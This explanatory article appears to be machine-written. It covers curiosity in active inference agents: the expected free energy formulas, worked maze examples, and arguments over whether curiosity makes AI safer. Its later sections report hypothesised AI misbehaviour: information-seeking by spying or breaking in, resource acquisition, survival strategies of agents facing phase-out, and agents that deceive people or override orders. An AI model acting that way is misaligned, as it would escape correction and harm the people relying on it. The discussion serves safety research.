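# Built-in curiosity in active inference agents: safety feature or hazard?

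## How an active inference agent weighs learning against its preferences

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act, and a method for building artificial ones. It began in neuroscience as the proposal that a brain continually predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the gap between the two. A brain can do this by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who researches AI alignment, gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea and is not. That person can drop the expectation or reach for the cup. Both reduce free energy, which measures the mismatch. When an agent chooses between courses of action, it doesn't yet have the observations that would follow, so it averages over what it might observe. This average is called the expected free energy, and the agent favours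 the course of action that scores lowest. Part of the score reflects how far the agent expects to get outcomes it prefers. The rest, which researchers call epistemic value, reflects how much it expects to learn. This in effect gives the agent a built-in curiosity, because it can have a reason to do something purely to gain information.

Researchers disagree about whether this curiosity makes an artificial agent safer or more dangerous. Some expect an agent that values information to check before it acts and to notice its own mistakes. Others answer that such an agent will explore, experiment and try to get access to things in order to find information. Alignment theorists already expect this behaviour from capable agents because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and information.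 Still others see curiosity as a setting that designers can turn up or down. Much of the dispute concerns corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. All of these positions appeal to the same formula.

### The agent's model and its preferences

Friston, Rigoli and colleagues set out that formula in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). They wanted a principled answer to the exploration–exploitation dilemma, the problem of when to use what one already knows and when to find out more. Their formula measures the value of both on one scale. The agent seeks information as long as there is some to gain, and then acts on its preferences. Engineering has an older, related idea, which Corva (2026) recounts in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. The control theorist Feldbaum observed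 that the controller of an uncertain process has to probe it as well as steer it, because deliberately disturbing the process shows how it responds and so improves later control.

The agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how the world changes and how it produces what the agent senses. At any moment the world is in some hidden state *s*, which the agent never sees directly, and the agent receives an observation *o*. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of milk in a fridge. Whether there is milk is a hidden state, and a look inside the fridge yields an observation. The model contains the probability of each observation in each hidden state, P(o | s), and the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A policy, π, is a sequence of actions the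 agent considers taking. For any policy, the agent can use its current beliefs to work out which states to expect, Q(s | π), and which observations, Q(o | π).

An active inference agent's preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes, C(o), in which unwanted outcomes have low probability. Reinforcement learning, which Leventov and plex describe in *Free Energy Principle* as the rival way of building agents, uses a numerical reward instead. The logarithm of an outcome's probability under C(o) serves as a reward, an interpretation that *Generalised free energy and active inference* makes explicit. In one simulation, Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave a large reward the value 4 and the starting position the value 0, which made the large reward e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the start under the agent's preferences.

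C expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities. Kulveit describes the biological version, which the literature calls "fixed priors" (he thinks the term unfortunate). A body expects to be at a certain temperature, and being cold doesn't change that expectation, so the person has to put on a sweater. Without something like this, he says, an active inference system would explore a little, make its surroundings more predictable, and have no drive towards anything useful. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues complain that some of the literature uses one symbol for both what the agent wants and what its model predicts. They call the first a "target" and the second a "forecast". Here C is the target and Q is the forecast.

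### The score

For one future step, the expected free energy of a policy is minus the expected information gain, minus the pragmatic value:

G(π) = − E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln C(o) ]

E is the average over what the agent expects to observe under the policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two match. In the first term, it compares the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after an observation with its beliefs before. An observation that would leave those beliefs unchanged contributes nothing. The second term is easiest to read as a penalty. An outcome with a preference of 0.60 has a penalty of −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and one with a preference of 0.01 has a penalty of 4.61. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

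Both terms are averages of natural logarithms, so they have the same unit, the nat. An observation that settles a fifty-fifty question yields ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, of information, which offsets 0.693 nats of expected penalty. The standard formula weights the two terms equally, but a designer can change this by multiplying the information term by a curiosity coefficient, β. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes β as an exchange rate between knowledge and goals.

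*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes an active inference agent as combining two older approaches to choosing actions. The paper shows that an agent without preferences picks whatever is most informative, which statisticians call optimal Bayesian design. If the information term is removed instead, the agent maximises expected utility.

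In many implementations, the agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the policy's score and γ, the precision, sets how strictly the agent follows the scores. The policy with the lowest score is the most likely choice. The agent nearly always picks it when precision is high, but often picks a worse one when precision is low.

### The curious form and the cautious form

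The same score has a second form that sounds much less adventurous, and a few lines of algebra connect the two. Written out, the information gain is an average difference between two logarithms, taken over states and observations together:

information gain = E[ ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π) ]

By Bayes' rule, the updated belief in a state is the old belief, multiplied by the likelihood of the observation in that state and divided by the overall probability of the observation:

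Q(s | o, π) = Q(s | π) × P(o | s) / Q(o | π)

Dividing both sides by Q(s | π) turns a ratio of beliefs about states into a ratio of probabilities of observations. The information gain is therefore also

information gain = E[ ln P(o | s) ] − E[ ln Q(o | π) ]

Putting this into the score gives

G(π) = − E[ ln P(o | s) ] + E[ ln Q(o | π) ] − E[ ln C(o) ]

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the hidden state. Its name is ambiguity, and a foggy place has more of it than a well-lit one. The last two terms together make up the divergence D( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ), the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers, and active inference researchers call that distance risk. So

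G(π) = ambiguity + risk

The first and last formulas describe the same agent making the same choices. In the first, the agent seeks observations that will change its beliefs. In the last, it avoids places where its senses are unreliable and outcomes that stray from its preferences. People can therefore quote the first formula to present active inference agents as inquisitive, or the last to present them as prudent. This is why each side of the safety debate can cite the mathematics, and why the mathematics in this form cannot settle the debate.

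A small example from Corva illustrates the two readings. An agent on a line can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its sensor gets noisier with distance, with a noise variance of 1 + x². Staying yields about 0.55 nats of information and moving about 0.17. One could call the agent curious, because it stays where it can learn more, or cautious, because it stays where its sensor works best. If the noise were the same everywhere, the two actions would yield equal information, and the curiosity term would cancel out of the comparison. Corva credits Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries with showing more generally that, in models with linear dynamics and fixed Gaussian noise, an agent that minimises the full expected free energy has no information-seeking drive, even though the formula contains a curiosity term.

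"Risk" here measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferences, not the chance of harm. It is zero when the two match exactly, including in the probability of unwanted outcomes. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.60 to a reward, 0.39 to a neutral outcome and 0.01 to a loss. A policy that leads to a certain reward and teaches the agent nothing scores 0.51. Another policy leads to the three outcomes with exactly the preferred probabilities, and which one occurs depends on a hidden state that the agent would discover by seeing the outcome. Its ambiguity and risk are both zero, so it scores zero, which is better than 0.51. The agent would therefore give up a certain reward and accept a 1% chance of a loss because of what it would learn.

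The two forms are exactly equal when preferences are about observations. Many papers, including that of Sajid and colleagues, state the risk in terms of hidden states instead, and Champion and colleagues show that risk over states plus ambiguity is only an upper bound on the score derived above. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives the same inequality and uses the smaller quantity as the standard definition. The two versions agree when each observation reveals the state without error. Otherwise they can differ, and preferences cannot always be translated from one to the other. Champion and colleagues consider a sensor that reads one of two states correctly 60% of the time, and an agent that prefers one reading with probability 0.8. No preferences over states can produce that preference, because the two states would need probabilities of 2 and −1.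 People who compare active inference systems should therefore check which version each one minimises.

### Curiosity about the situation and curiosity about how the world works

So far the agent has known how its world works and has been unsure only which state the world is in. It may also be unsure of its model's parameters, the numbers that describe how states produce observations and how actions change states. Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions, "Is there milk in my tea?", which is about a hidden state, and "What does milky tea taste like?", which is about parameters. Someone who has never had milky tea could be certain that the cup contains milk and still not know how it tastes.

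Uncertainty about parameters adds another term to the score:

G(π) = − information about states − information about parameters − pragmatic value

de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call the added term novelty. The answer to a question about parameters usually stays useful, whereas knowledge of the current state goes out of date when the state changes.

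The two kinds of curiosity can favor opposite choices. An agent that is certain an option pays off half the time has nothing to learn about the payoff rate, and it avoids the option because the unpredictable outcome counts as ambiguity. An agent that guesses the same rate from little evidence is drawn to the option because trying it can improve the agent's model.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated this with an artificial rat that chose, over 32 trials, between a safe side with a small certain reward and a risky side with a large uncertain one. The rat did not know the odds of getting the large reward. When they were 50%, it tried the risky side repeatedly at first, became confident of the odds after about ten trials, and then settled for the safe reward. When they were 75%, it kept choosing the risky side. With the parameter term removed and the precision high, the rat never found out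 that the risky side was better. In a noisier version of the same agent, the rat eventually found this out by choosing the risky side at random.

In a second set of simulations, the rat knew that the risky side gave a reward either 75% or 25% of the time, and it could check a cue to find out which. When the odds changed at random from trial to trial, it checked the cue every time. When the odds stayed the same, it checked the cue for about the first third of the experiment and then went straight to the reward. Other simulations used agents with just one kind of curiosity. In the first maze, which had no cue, an agent with only the state term avoided the risky side altogether because the outcomes there were ambiguous and there was no hidden state left to discover. An agent with only the parameter term did poorly when the odds changed at random, since nothing it learned on one trial carried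 over to the next.

So whether curiosity makes an agent careful or reckless depends on the kind of curiosity. Curiosity about states tends to lead an agent to a vantage point or a reliable instrument. Curiosity about parameters leads it to things it has not tried, and trying them may be the only way to learn what they do.

### A reward in one of two arms

The T-maze is the standard test of how an agent balances learning against its preferences. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* calls it a minimal task for this purpose, and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) uses one. A simplified version is small enough to work out by hand.

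A reward is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the other arm holds a loss. The agent can stay where it is, look at a cue that reliably shows where the reward is, or enter an arm without checking the cue. Its preferences are 0.60 for the reward, 0.39 for a neutral outcome and 0.01 for the loss. It has no preference among cue readings, which adds the same constant to every score and so does not affect the comparison.

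Staying put gives a neutral outcome, at a penalty of −ln 0.39 = 0.94, and no information. Looking at the cue also gives a neutral outcome, but it resolves a fifty-fifty uncertainty, which reduces the penalty by 0.69 nats. Entering an arm provides as much information as the cue, but it gives the reward or the loss with equal probability, at an average penalty of ½ × 0.51 + ½ × 4.61 = 2.56 before the information is counted.

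| Policy | Expected penalty | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Look at the cue | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Enter an arm blindly | 2.56 | 0.69 | 1.86 |

(Rounding accounts for a stray hundredth in the last row.)

The agent looks at the cue. Curiosity leads it to look rather than stay, because the two policies carry the same penalty and differ only in what the agent learns. Looking and gambling yield exactly the same information, so the agent's choice to look rather than gamble comes from the penalty on the loss, not from curiosity.

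The other form of the score, risk plus ambiguity, gives the same numbers. Given the hidden state, each policy leads to one definite observation, so ambiguity is zero for every policy and the whole score is risk. Looking scores well because the agent's predictions are spread over two possible cue readings, which brings them closer to its flat preferences over readings.

Without the cue, an agent with the preferences above stays put, because staying scores 0.94, lower than the 1.86 for entering an arm blind. It would enter if β rose above about 2.3, because each nat of information would then cancel 2.3 units of penalty. It would also enter at the ordinary setting of β if its preferences were milder. With preferences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, staying scores 1.20 and entering scores 0.71. Without the information term, entering would score 1.41 and the agent would stay. Whether curiosity leads to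 a careful look or a blind gamble therefore depends on the agent's alternatives, how strongly its designer made it dislike the loss, and the weight of the information term.

The agent's choices also depend on its precision, γ. When the cue is back in place and the agent has its original preferences and γ = 1, it looks at the cue 59% of the time, stays put 29% of the time and enters an arm blindly 12% of the time. At γ = 4, it looks at the cue 94% of the time and enters an arm blindly less than 0.2% of the time.

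Epistemic value differs from what decision theorists call the value of information, because the agent would give the look the same score even if both arms were bricked up and the reading could not affect anything it did afterwards. When the arms are open, the agent still needs a way to use what it learns. A planner that scores only fixed sequences of actions can consider "look, then go left", which ends in a loss half the time, while a planner whose later actions can depend on what it sees can consider "look, then enter the arm the cue indicates". The second step of that plan has a penalty of only 0.51 and brings the total to 0.76, against 1.88 for staying put twice. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this in a maze where visiting the cue sends the agent to a random location, so no fixed sequence can make good use of the cue. Agents without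 an information term did not seek the cue. Agents with the term but with fixed sequences could not reliably succeed using what they learned. Agents with both the term and flexible plans solved the maze.

### The size of these systems

Systems that compute this score in full are tiny. The cue experiment of Schwartenbeck and colleagues has eight hidden states (four locations in each of two contexts) and seven possible observations. The maze of Nuijten and de Vries, which is new and harder than usual, has seven locations, a knob with five settings, and eight actions. Champion and colleagues note that one reason for the small scale is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With eight actions, a ten-step plan already has more than a billion possible sequences. Faster search methods help, and some researchers replace the exact quantities with approximations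 inside neural networks. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes an agent that uses the disagreement among several learned predictors instead of calculating its information gain.

Today's leading AI models are neural networks that do not choose what to do by computing an expected free energy. Kulveit regards language models as an unusual relative of active inference systems, since they too learn by predicting their input, but he thinks they lack a fast loop between acting and learning. A person who moves a hand sees at once that it has moved. A language model's words can change the world, but the results reach its training slowly, if at all. Results from eight-state mazes show what the expected free energy formula implies for an agent that follows it exactly, but they are weak evidence about how a language model would behave.

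## The case that built-in curiosity makes agents cautious and self-correcting

Language models might help active inference scale beyond eight-state mazes. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes agents that choose actions by expected free energy, while a language model supplies their knowledge and writes out their beliefs in ordinary sentences. Wen, a researcher at IBM, argues that such agents would be safer by design, whereas developers now add safety measures after building a system. Wen contrasts them with reinforcement learning agents, which maximise a reward and so may turn to reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing what the designer intended) or explore dangerously. An active inference agent tries to keep its picture of the world stable and predictable, which Wen calls a "natural" risk aversion. Wen also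 argues that exploring to gain information makes the agent inherently able to check and correct itself.

Two other papers make related arguments. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) calls curiosity an "existential imperative" and says that being intelligent partly means being curious. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) applies expected free energy directly to AI alignment. Friston, the neuroscientist who originated active inference, co-wrote both papers, and he and Da Costa both list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems.

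Together these writers claim that a curious agent resolves its uncertainty before committing itself, avoids ambiguous and unpredictable situations, corrects its mistakes by testing its own beliefs, and becomes less curious once there is nothing left to learn. These four claims rest on different parts of the theory, so one could be true of an agent without the others being true.

### Asking before acting

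Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that receives an unclear request. They say that in an unfamiliar setting the drive to reduce ambiguity dominates at first, so the agent explores until it knows enough to judge the risks. The assistant would therefore ask clarifying questions before starting the task. In the view of Friston and colleagues, a truly intelligent generative AI would also ask people questions, because it would become curious about its users and want to know what they were likely to choose.

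In theory, an active inference agent seeks information because its score depends on its beliefs. Simple forms of reinforcement learning assign value to states of the world. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) points out that uncertainty is a property of beliefs, so no value function of states can capture the value of reducing it. A reward maximiser that takes its own beliefs into account when planning will also ask a question if the answer could improve its later choices, but an active inference agent has a reason to ask even when it foresees no use for the answer.

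Suppose the assistant thinks the likelier of two readings of a request is right with probability p, and its preferences are the ones from the T-maze: 0.60 for a satisfied user, 0.39 for a neutral outcome such as a pause for a question, and 0.01 for having done the wrong thing. Asking carries a penalty of 0.94, while acting on the likelier reading carries an average penalty of 0.51p + 4.61(1 − p). The curiosity terms cancel because the user's answer and the user's reaction to the finished task would both reveal what the user meant. An assistant that looks one step ahead therefore asks until it is about 89% sure. With the milder preferences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, it stops asking at about 61%.

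As in the T-maze, whether the agent asks or tries depends on how strongly it prefers to avoid mistakes. These agents resolve uncertainty before committing when they can ask an easy, safe question and mistakes carry a heavy penalty.

### Staying away from the unpredictable

The claim of natural risk aversion draws on the other form of the score, risk plus ambiguity. Wen expects the drive to avoid surprise to make agents robust when conditions differ from those they learned in. Da Costa and colleagues give a more exact reason to expect caution. They describe the risk term as "mode-seeking", meaning it keeps the agent among the outcomes its preferences make most probable.

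The risk averages the logarithm of Q/C over the outcomes the agent predicts. If a policy gives substantial probability to an outcome that has almost no probability under C, the ratio is huge and the policy scores badly. Leaving out an outcome that has a reasonable probability under C adds much less to the risk. A policy certain to produce an outcome with a preferred probability of one in a million has a penalty of 13.8 nats, about as much as the agent would gain by settling twenty fifty-fifty questions. If the outcome is possible but not certain, the penalty shrinks in proportion to its probability. If C gives an outcome zero probability, even a small chance of it makes the penalty infinite, and no finite amount of information can make up for that.

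Other safety researchers have proposed penalising agents for large and irreversible changes to their surroundings, and Da Costa and colleagues consider this consistent with the risk aversion their formula produces. The similarity is loose, because the expected free energy has no term for whether an outcome can be undone. An irreversible outcome scores badly only if the designer, or whatever process shaped the preferences, gave it a low probability.

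The aversion to unpredictable situations also does not hold for an agent that is still learning its model's parameters, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues showed with a simulated rat. Wen's account of risk aversion does not include this exception.

### Copying acceptable outcomes instead of maximising a reward

Replacing a reward with a distribution of preferred outcomes may have safety benefits of its own. Friston and colleagues regard Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference in which the agent cares little about any outcome except the reward. Their agents have preferences about many things, some strict (not being eaten) and some loose (coffee rather than tea in the morning). Such an agent looks for behaviour that satisfies many constraints well enough, so a plan that satisfied one preference extremely well and the others badly would score poorly.

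Some supporters would base the agent's preferences on human behaviour. Designers would record what people did in some area of work and how it turned out, choosing people whose decisions were acceptable, even if not optimal. The joint distribution of actions and outcomes would become the agent's target, and an agent that matched it would behave, on average, like the people in the record. The target has to include actions because an agent that matched only the outcomes could reach familiar results by unfamiliar means. The standard worry is that a reward maximiser told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Nobody in the record has done that, so the matching agent would avoid it. To get better results, designers could shift the outcome distribution slightly, leave the action distribution unchanged, retrain the agent and check what happened before shifting the outcomes again.

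Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, supply a suitable objective, which they call the free energy of the expected future. For one future step it is

F(π) = − information gain + E[ D( Q(o | s, π) ‖ C(o) ) ]

This differs from the expected free energy in its second term, which compares whole distributions where the original only averages −ln C(o). Written out, the second term is E[ ln P(o | s) ] − E[ ln C(o) ]. The information gain is E[ ln P(o | s) ] − E[ ln Q(o | π) ], as before. The likelihoods cancel, and if the agent's inference is exact, what remains is

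F(π) = E[ ln Q(o | π) ] − E[ ln C(o) ] = D( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) )

This objective is the risk term alone. An agent that follows it only matches its predicted outcomes to its preferred ones, and its curiosity is a by-product of the matching. Without the ambiguity term, the agent has no reason to avoid places where its senses are unreliable. Supporters who want that caution need the ordinary expected free energy, but an agent that follows it will depart from the human pattern whenever doing so reduces ambiguity enough.

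Tschantz and colleagues tested the objective on simulated control problems. In one, a car earns a reward only when it reaches a goal on a hill, and their agent solved the problem within a single trial. In a maze with no rewards, the agent explored much more of the maze than one that moved at random. These results show that the objective supports learning and exploration, but they provide little evidence about safety, since the target was a distribution of rewards and no human behaviour was involved.

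A human target would be hard to obtain. Many of the most important actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory, and a recording may not show whether someone moved a hand on purpose or because their elbow was bumped. The record also contains people's mistakes, which a faithful copy would repeat at the same rate. It can't contain anything new, so if every outcome missing from it has a probability of zero, the agent will avoid a new medicine as strictly as a new catastrophe. If designers reserve some probability for unprecedented outcomes, the agent needs another way to tell good ones from bad, which the record was supposed to provide.

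### Testing and repairing beliefs

An agent can't check a belief unless it has some idea of how confident to be in it. Friston and colleagues argue that AI systems should have explicit beliefs, each with a measure of confidence, and should act to reduce their uncertainty. They distinguish noise in a measurement, such as a blurred image, from doubt about what the image shows (a duck or a rabbit) and from ignorance of what rabbits look like. An agent that represents these separately can choose a suitable remedy for each. Friston and colleagues regard most current AI systems as black boxes, but think auditors could query a model of this kind directly and examine its inferences afterwards.

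Wen describes how an agent might correct itself while working on a visual puzzle. The agent uses a language model to read the picture and a program to read the same grid as numbers. If the two readings differ, the agent's free energy rises, so it has to investigate. It could repeat both readings to see which is stable, or bring in a third instrument. If the readings agree, the agent carries on. If errors persist whatever the agent does, a higher-level agent creates new agents with different starting beliefs and preferences, in case the old assumptions were the problem.

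Wen also proposes an internal check in which the agent evaluates its plans by both forms of the expected free energy (information gain with preferences, and ambiguity with risk) and revises its reasoning until the two evaluations agree. Since the forms are mathematically equal, a disagreement would mean that the language model had made a reasoning error. But an agent with a false model of the world would get the same wrong answer from both forms, and would need outside evidence to discover the error. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curiosity is Knowledge* that enough curiosity leads an agent to correct beliefs under certain conditions.

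An agent's ability to correct its goals would matter even more for safety. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a standard reward learner has no principled way to resolve doubt about whether its reward is the right one, because the reward lies outside its inference. An active inference agent's preferences, however, are part of its generative model. Da Costa and colleagues note that these preferences can depend on data, which means the agent can learn them.

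Placing preferences inside the model gives designers an opportunity, but it doesn't make the agent question those preferences. An agent with fixed preferences treats evidence as a reason to change the world, like the cold person in Kulveit's example who puts on a sweater. For the agent to doubt its goals, its designer would have to make it uncertain about them and decide what should count as evidence. A designer could build the same uncertainty into a reward-maximising agent.

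### Curiosity that runs out

The expected information gain from an observation cannot exceed the agent's remaining uncertainty. The most it can expect to gain falls from 0.69 nats on a fifty-fifty question to 0.20 when it is 95% sure of the answer, and to 0.06 at 99%. The agent's drive to investigate any one question therefore weakens as it learns, without anyone having to reduce its curiosity. The simulated rat stopped checking its cue, as this predicts. Wen contrasts this weakening drive with exploration driven by novelty alone.

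*Pragmatic Curiosity* adds a schedule for the curiosity coefficient, β, that strengthens the effect. One part of the schedule estimates how large β must be for information to compete with the agent's other goals. The other part tracks the remaining uncertainty and reduces β as that uncertainty approaches a chosen floor, usually zero or the amount that no observation could remove. Wen hopes that agents will also learn to limit their own efforts. In one of Wen's imagined examples, an agent that has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) on a puzzle postpones it and moves on to another.

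The argument that curiosity fades is mathematically sound for any single question, and in a small maze the questions soon run out. It is less reassuring for an agent in the open world, where answering one question often raises others. An agent that can expand its own model, as Da Costa and colleagues intend theirs to do, can also become uncertain about more things.

### Curiosity about people

Da Costa and colleagues consider people the most important thing for an agent to learn about. They define an empathetic agent as one that models the mental states of other agents as well as the objects around it. Such an agent would also try to reduce ambiguity about other agents, so it would be naturally curious about people and cautious with them. It might ask people about their plans and how they are doing. It would then infer their preferences and could act on them.

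They illustrate the idea with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A person's well-being, in their definition, is the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model gives to what the person experiences. Harm is the same quantity with a minus sign. An agent devoted to the First Law would minimise

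G = D( predicted harm ‖ preferred harm ) + ambiguity about harm

where the preferred distribution makes low harm much more probable than high harm. The agent has a reason to keep the person well and a reason to find out how the person is. Asimov's other laws require obedience and self-protection, and Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent to learn both as means to the first. Disobeying people harms them, in this sense of harm, and a robot that no longer exists can't help anyone.

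Da Costa and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and say that nobody has yet developed agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own. They also warn that empathy alone doesn't guarantee safety. An adversary could use a detailed model of someone to manipulate or deceive them, and a benevolent agent might tell white lies. It might even override explicit orders if it judged that people would be better off, so Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. Curiosity about people would give an agent knowledge of them, but its preferences would determine how it used that knowledge.

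The public is more familiar with a different claim about curiosity, that a curious AI would spare people because they are interesting. At the launch of his company xAI, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such an AI would rather watch humanity develop than look at rocks, though he called this probable, not certain. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes a similar prediction in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). Wen, Friston and Da Costa do not rely on this idea, and it faces a strong objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer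 as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know and lose interest, which would be dangerous if people's safety depended on being interesting. Schmidhuber himself, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it".

### What Wen predicts the agents would do

Wen's own safety case relies on more than curiosity. Active inference models usually consist of tables of numbers, which Wen considers as hard to read as the weights of a neural network. Wen would replace them with sentences about what the agent expects to observe, how its actions change things, what it prefers and what it believed at the start. A language model would write and revise these sentences. Many such agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top. Preferences would pass down and reports of prediction errors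 would pass up. An error in one agent could spread only if a higher agent approved it, and several agents could check an important decision. Wen also expects the drive to minimise surprise to make the agents responsive to correction, though that would depend on what they initially expected.

The framework is conceptual. Wen reports no experiments and calls the framework's predictions hypothetical. Wen proposes to test it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The tests would also measure how agents respond to human feedback mid-task and whether their preferences drift from the original constraints.

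Surprisingly for a safety proposal, Wen expects instrumental convergence to emerge as the agents evolve, and attributes it to active inference itself rather than to anything a programmer put in. The agents would manage their resources to get the most information from each computation, and form coalitions to share knowledge. They would protect their own stability by revising their beliefs cautiously, and build reputations they could use to bargain for resources. Wen considers these tendencies relevant to safety and hopes the architecture will keep them beneficial.

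The safeguards against dangerous forms of convergence are separate from the agents' curiosity. Agents would have to state every instrumental goal in plain language as an extension of their core preferences, and people could audit the record of how each agent used its resources and how well it predicted. Both safeguards depend on the agent's sentences accurately describing what drives it, and Wen acknowledges that research on the inner workings of language models casts doubt on this. Wen also criticises Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, because the model may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to its behaviour. An agent's sentences about its beliefs and goals could become unconnected to its behaviour in the same way. Wen wants future experiments to watch for, among other things, the survival strategies of obsolete agents about to be phased out.

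## The case that built-in curiosity is a hazard

Wen hopes that the right architecture will keep an agent's instrumental goals beneficial. Alignment theorists have worried about instrumental goals, such as gathering information, since the 2000s. The further concern with built-in curiosity is that an active inference agent also seeks information for its own sake, which gives it a reason to keep investigating after it has finished its assigned task.

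### Information as a means to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a drive to explore, and lists trading, spying, breaking in and using better sensors as ways to acquire information. The list includes both honest and dishonest methods because an agent with no preference about how it learns would use whichever worked best.

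Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and discussed information as part of cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are. Bostrom expects this to hold for many kinds of information but not all. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and acquiring and keeping knowledge takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

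A footnote in the same paper is more relevant to active inference. Bostrom explains that in formal models, the value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it. This value is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never affect a decision. But these models assume that knowledge has no final value, meaning that the agent values knowledge only as a means to other goals. That assumption is false for an active inference agent, because its score rewards learning directly.

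Not everyone accepts that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous behaviour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts information as a form of power and reviews the doubts of two philosophers. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical theorems do not support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney finds some truth in the original claim, but it may predict less than people hope, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals often cannot tell which of its options would give it more power.

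This dispute matters less for an agent with a built-in information term. Its designer wrote information seeking into its score, so nobody has to infer from its goals that it will seek information. The term also ranks any two observations by how many nats of information each is expected to yield, so an observer who knows the agent's model and beliefs can tell which one the term scores higher without knowing the agent's preferences.

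### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Let U(a, s) be the utility of taking action *a* when the world is in state *s*, and let *e* be the evidence. Then

max over a of E[ U(a, s) ] ≤ E over e of ( max over a of E[ U(a, s) | e ] )

On the left, the agent commits to the action that looks best now, while on the right it sees the evidence first and then picks the action that looks best. The action that looks best now will still be available after the agent looks, and taking it regardless of the evidence would do as well on average as never looking. Choosing again after seeing the evidence does at least as well on average, and it does better if at least one possible result would make a different action better.

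The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Gathering the evidence must not use up anything the agent values. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it must expect to keep doing both after it looks. Looking must not change the available actions or their consequences, as it would if a rival noticed and reacted. The agent must also place no value, positive or negative, on knowledge for its own sake. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, under the agent's own probabilities, so an unlucky piece of evidence can still mislead it.

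Suppose a prize with a utility of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, with an empty room behind the other. The agent can open one door or accept a sure payment with a utility of 0.6. Without more information it takes the payment, because opening a door is worth only 0.5 on average. A free hint that is always right is worth 0.4, because the agent would get the prize instead of the payment. A hint that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.1, and one that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would still take the payment.

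| What the agent learns | Value of information (utility) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that is right 55% of the time | 0 | 0.005 |
| A hint that is right 70% of the time | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| A hint that is always right | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| A fifty-fifty fact unrelated to the doors | 0 | 0.69 |

Good's theorem explains why almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather information, and why a small penalty for looking can remove that reason. With no penalty, an ordinary maximiser will look at all four items, or at least be indifferent to looking. If each look lowers utility by 0.05, it will still look at the 70% hint or the perfect one, but it will ignore the other two.

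### Paying for facts that no decision needs

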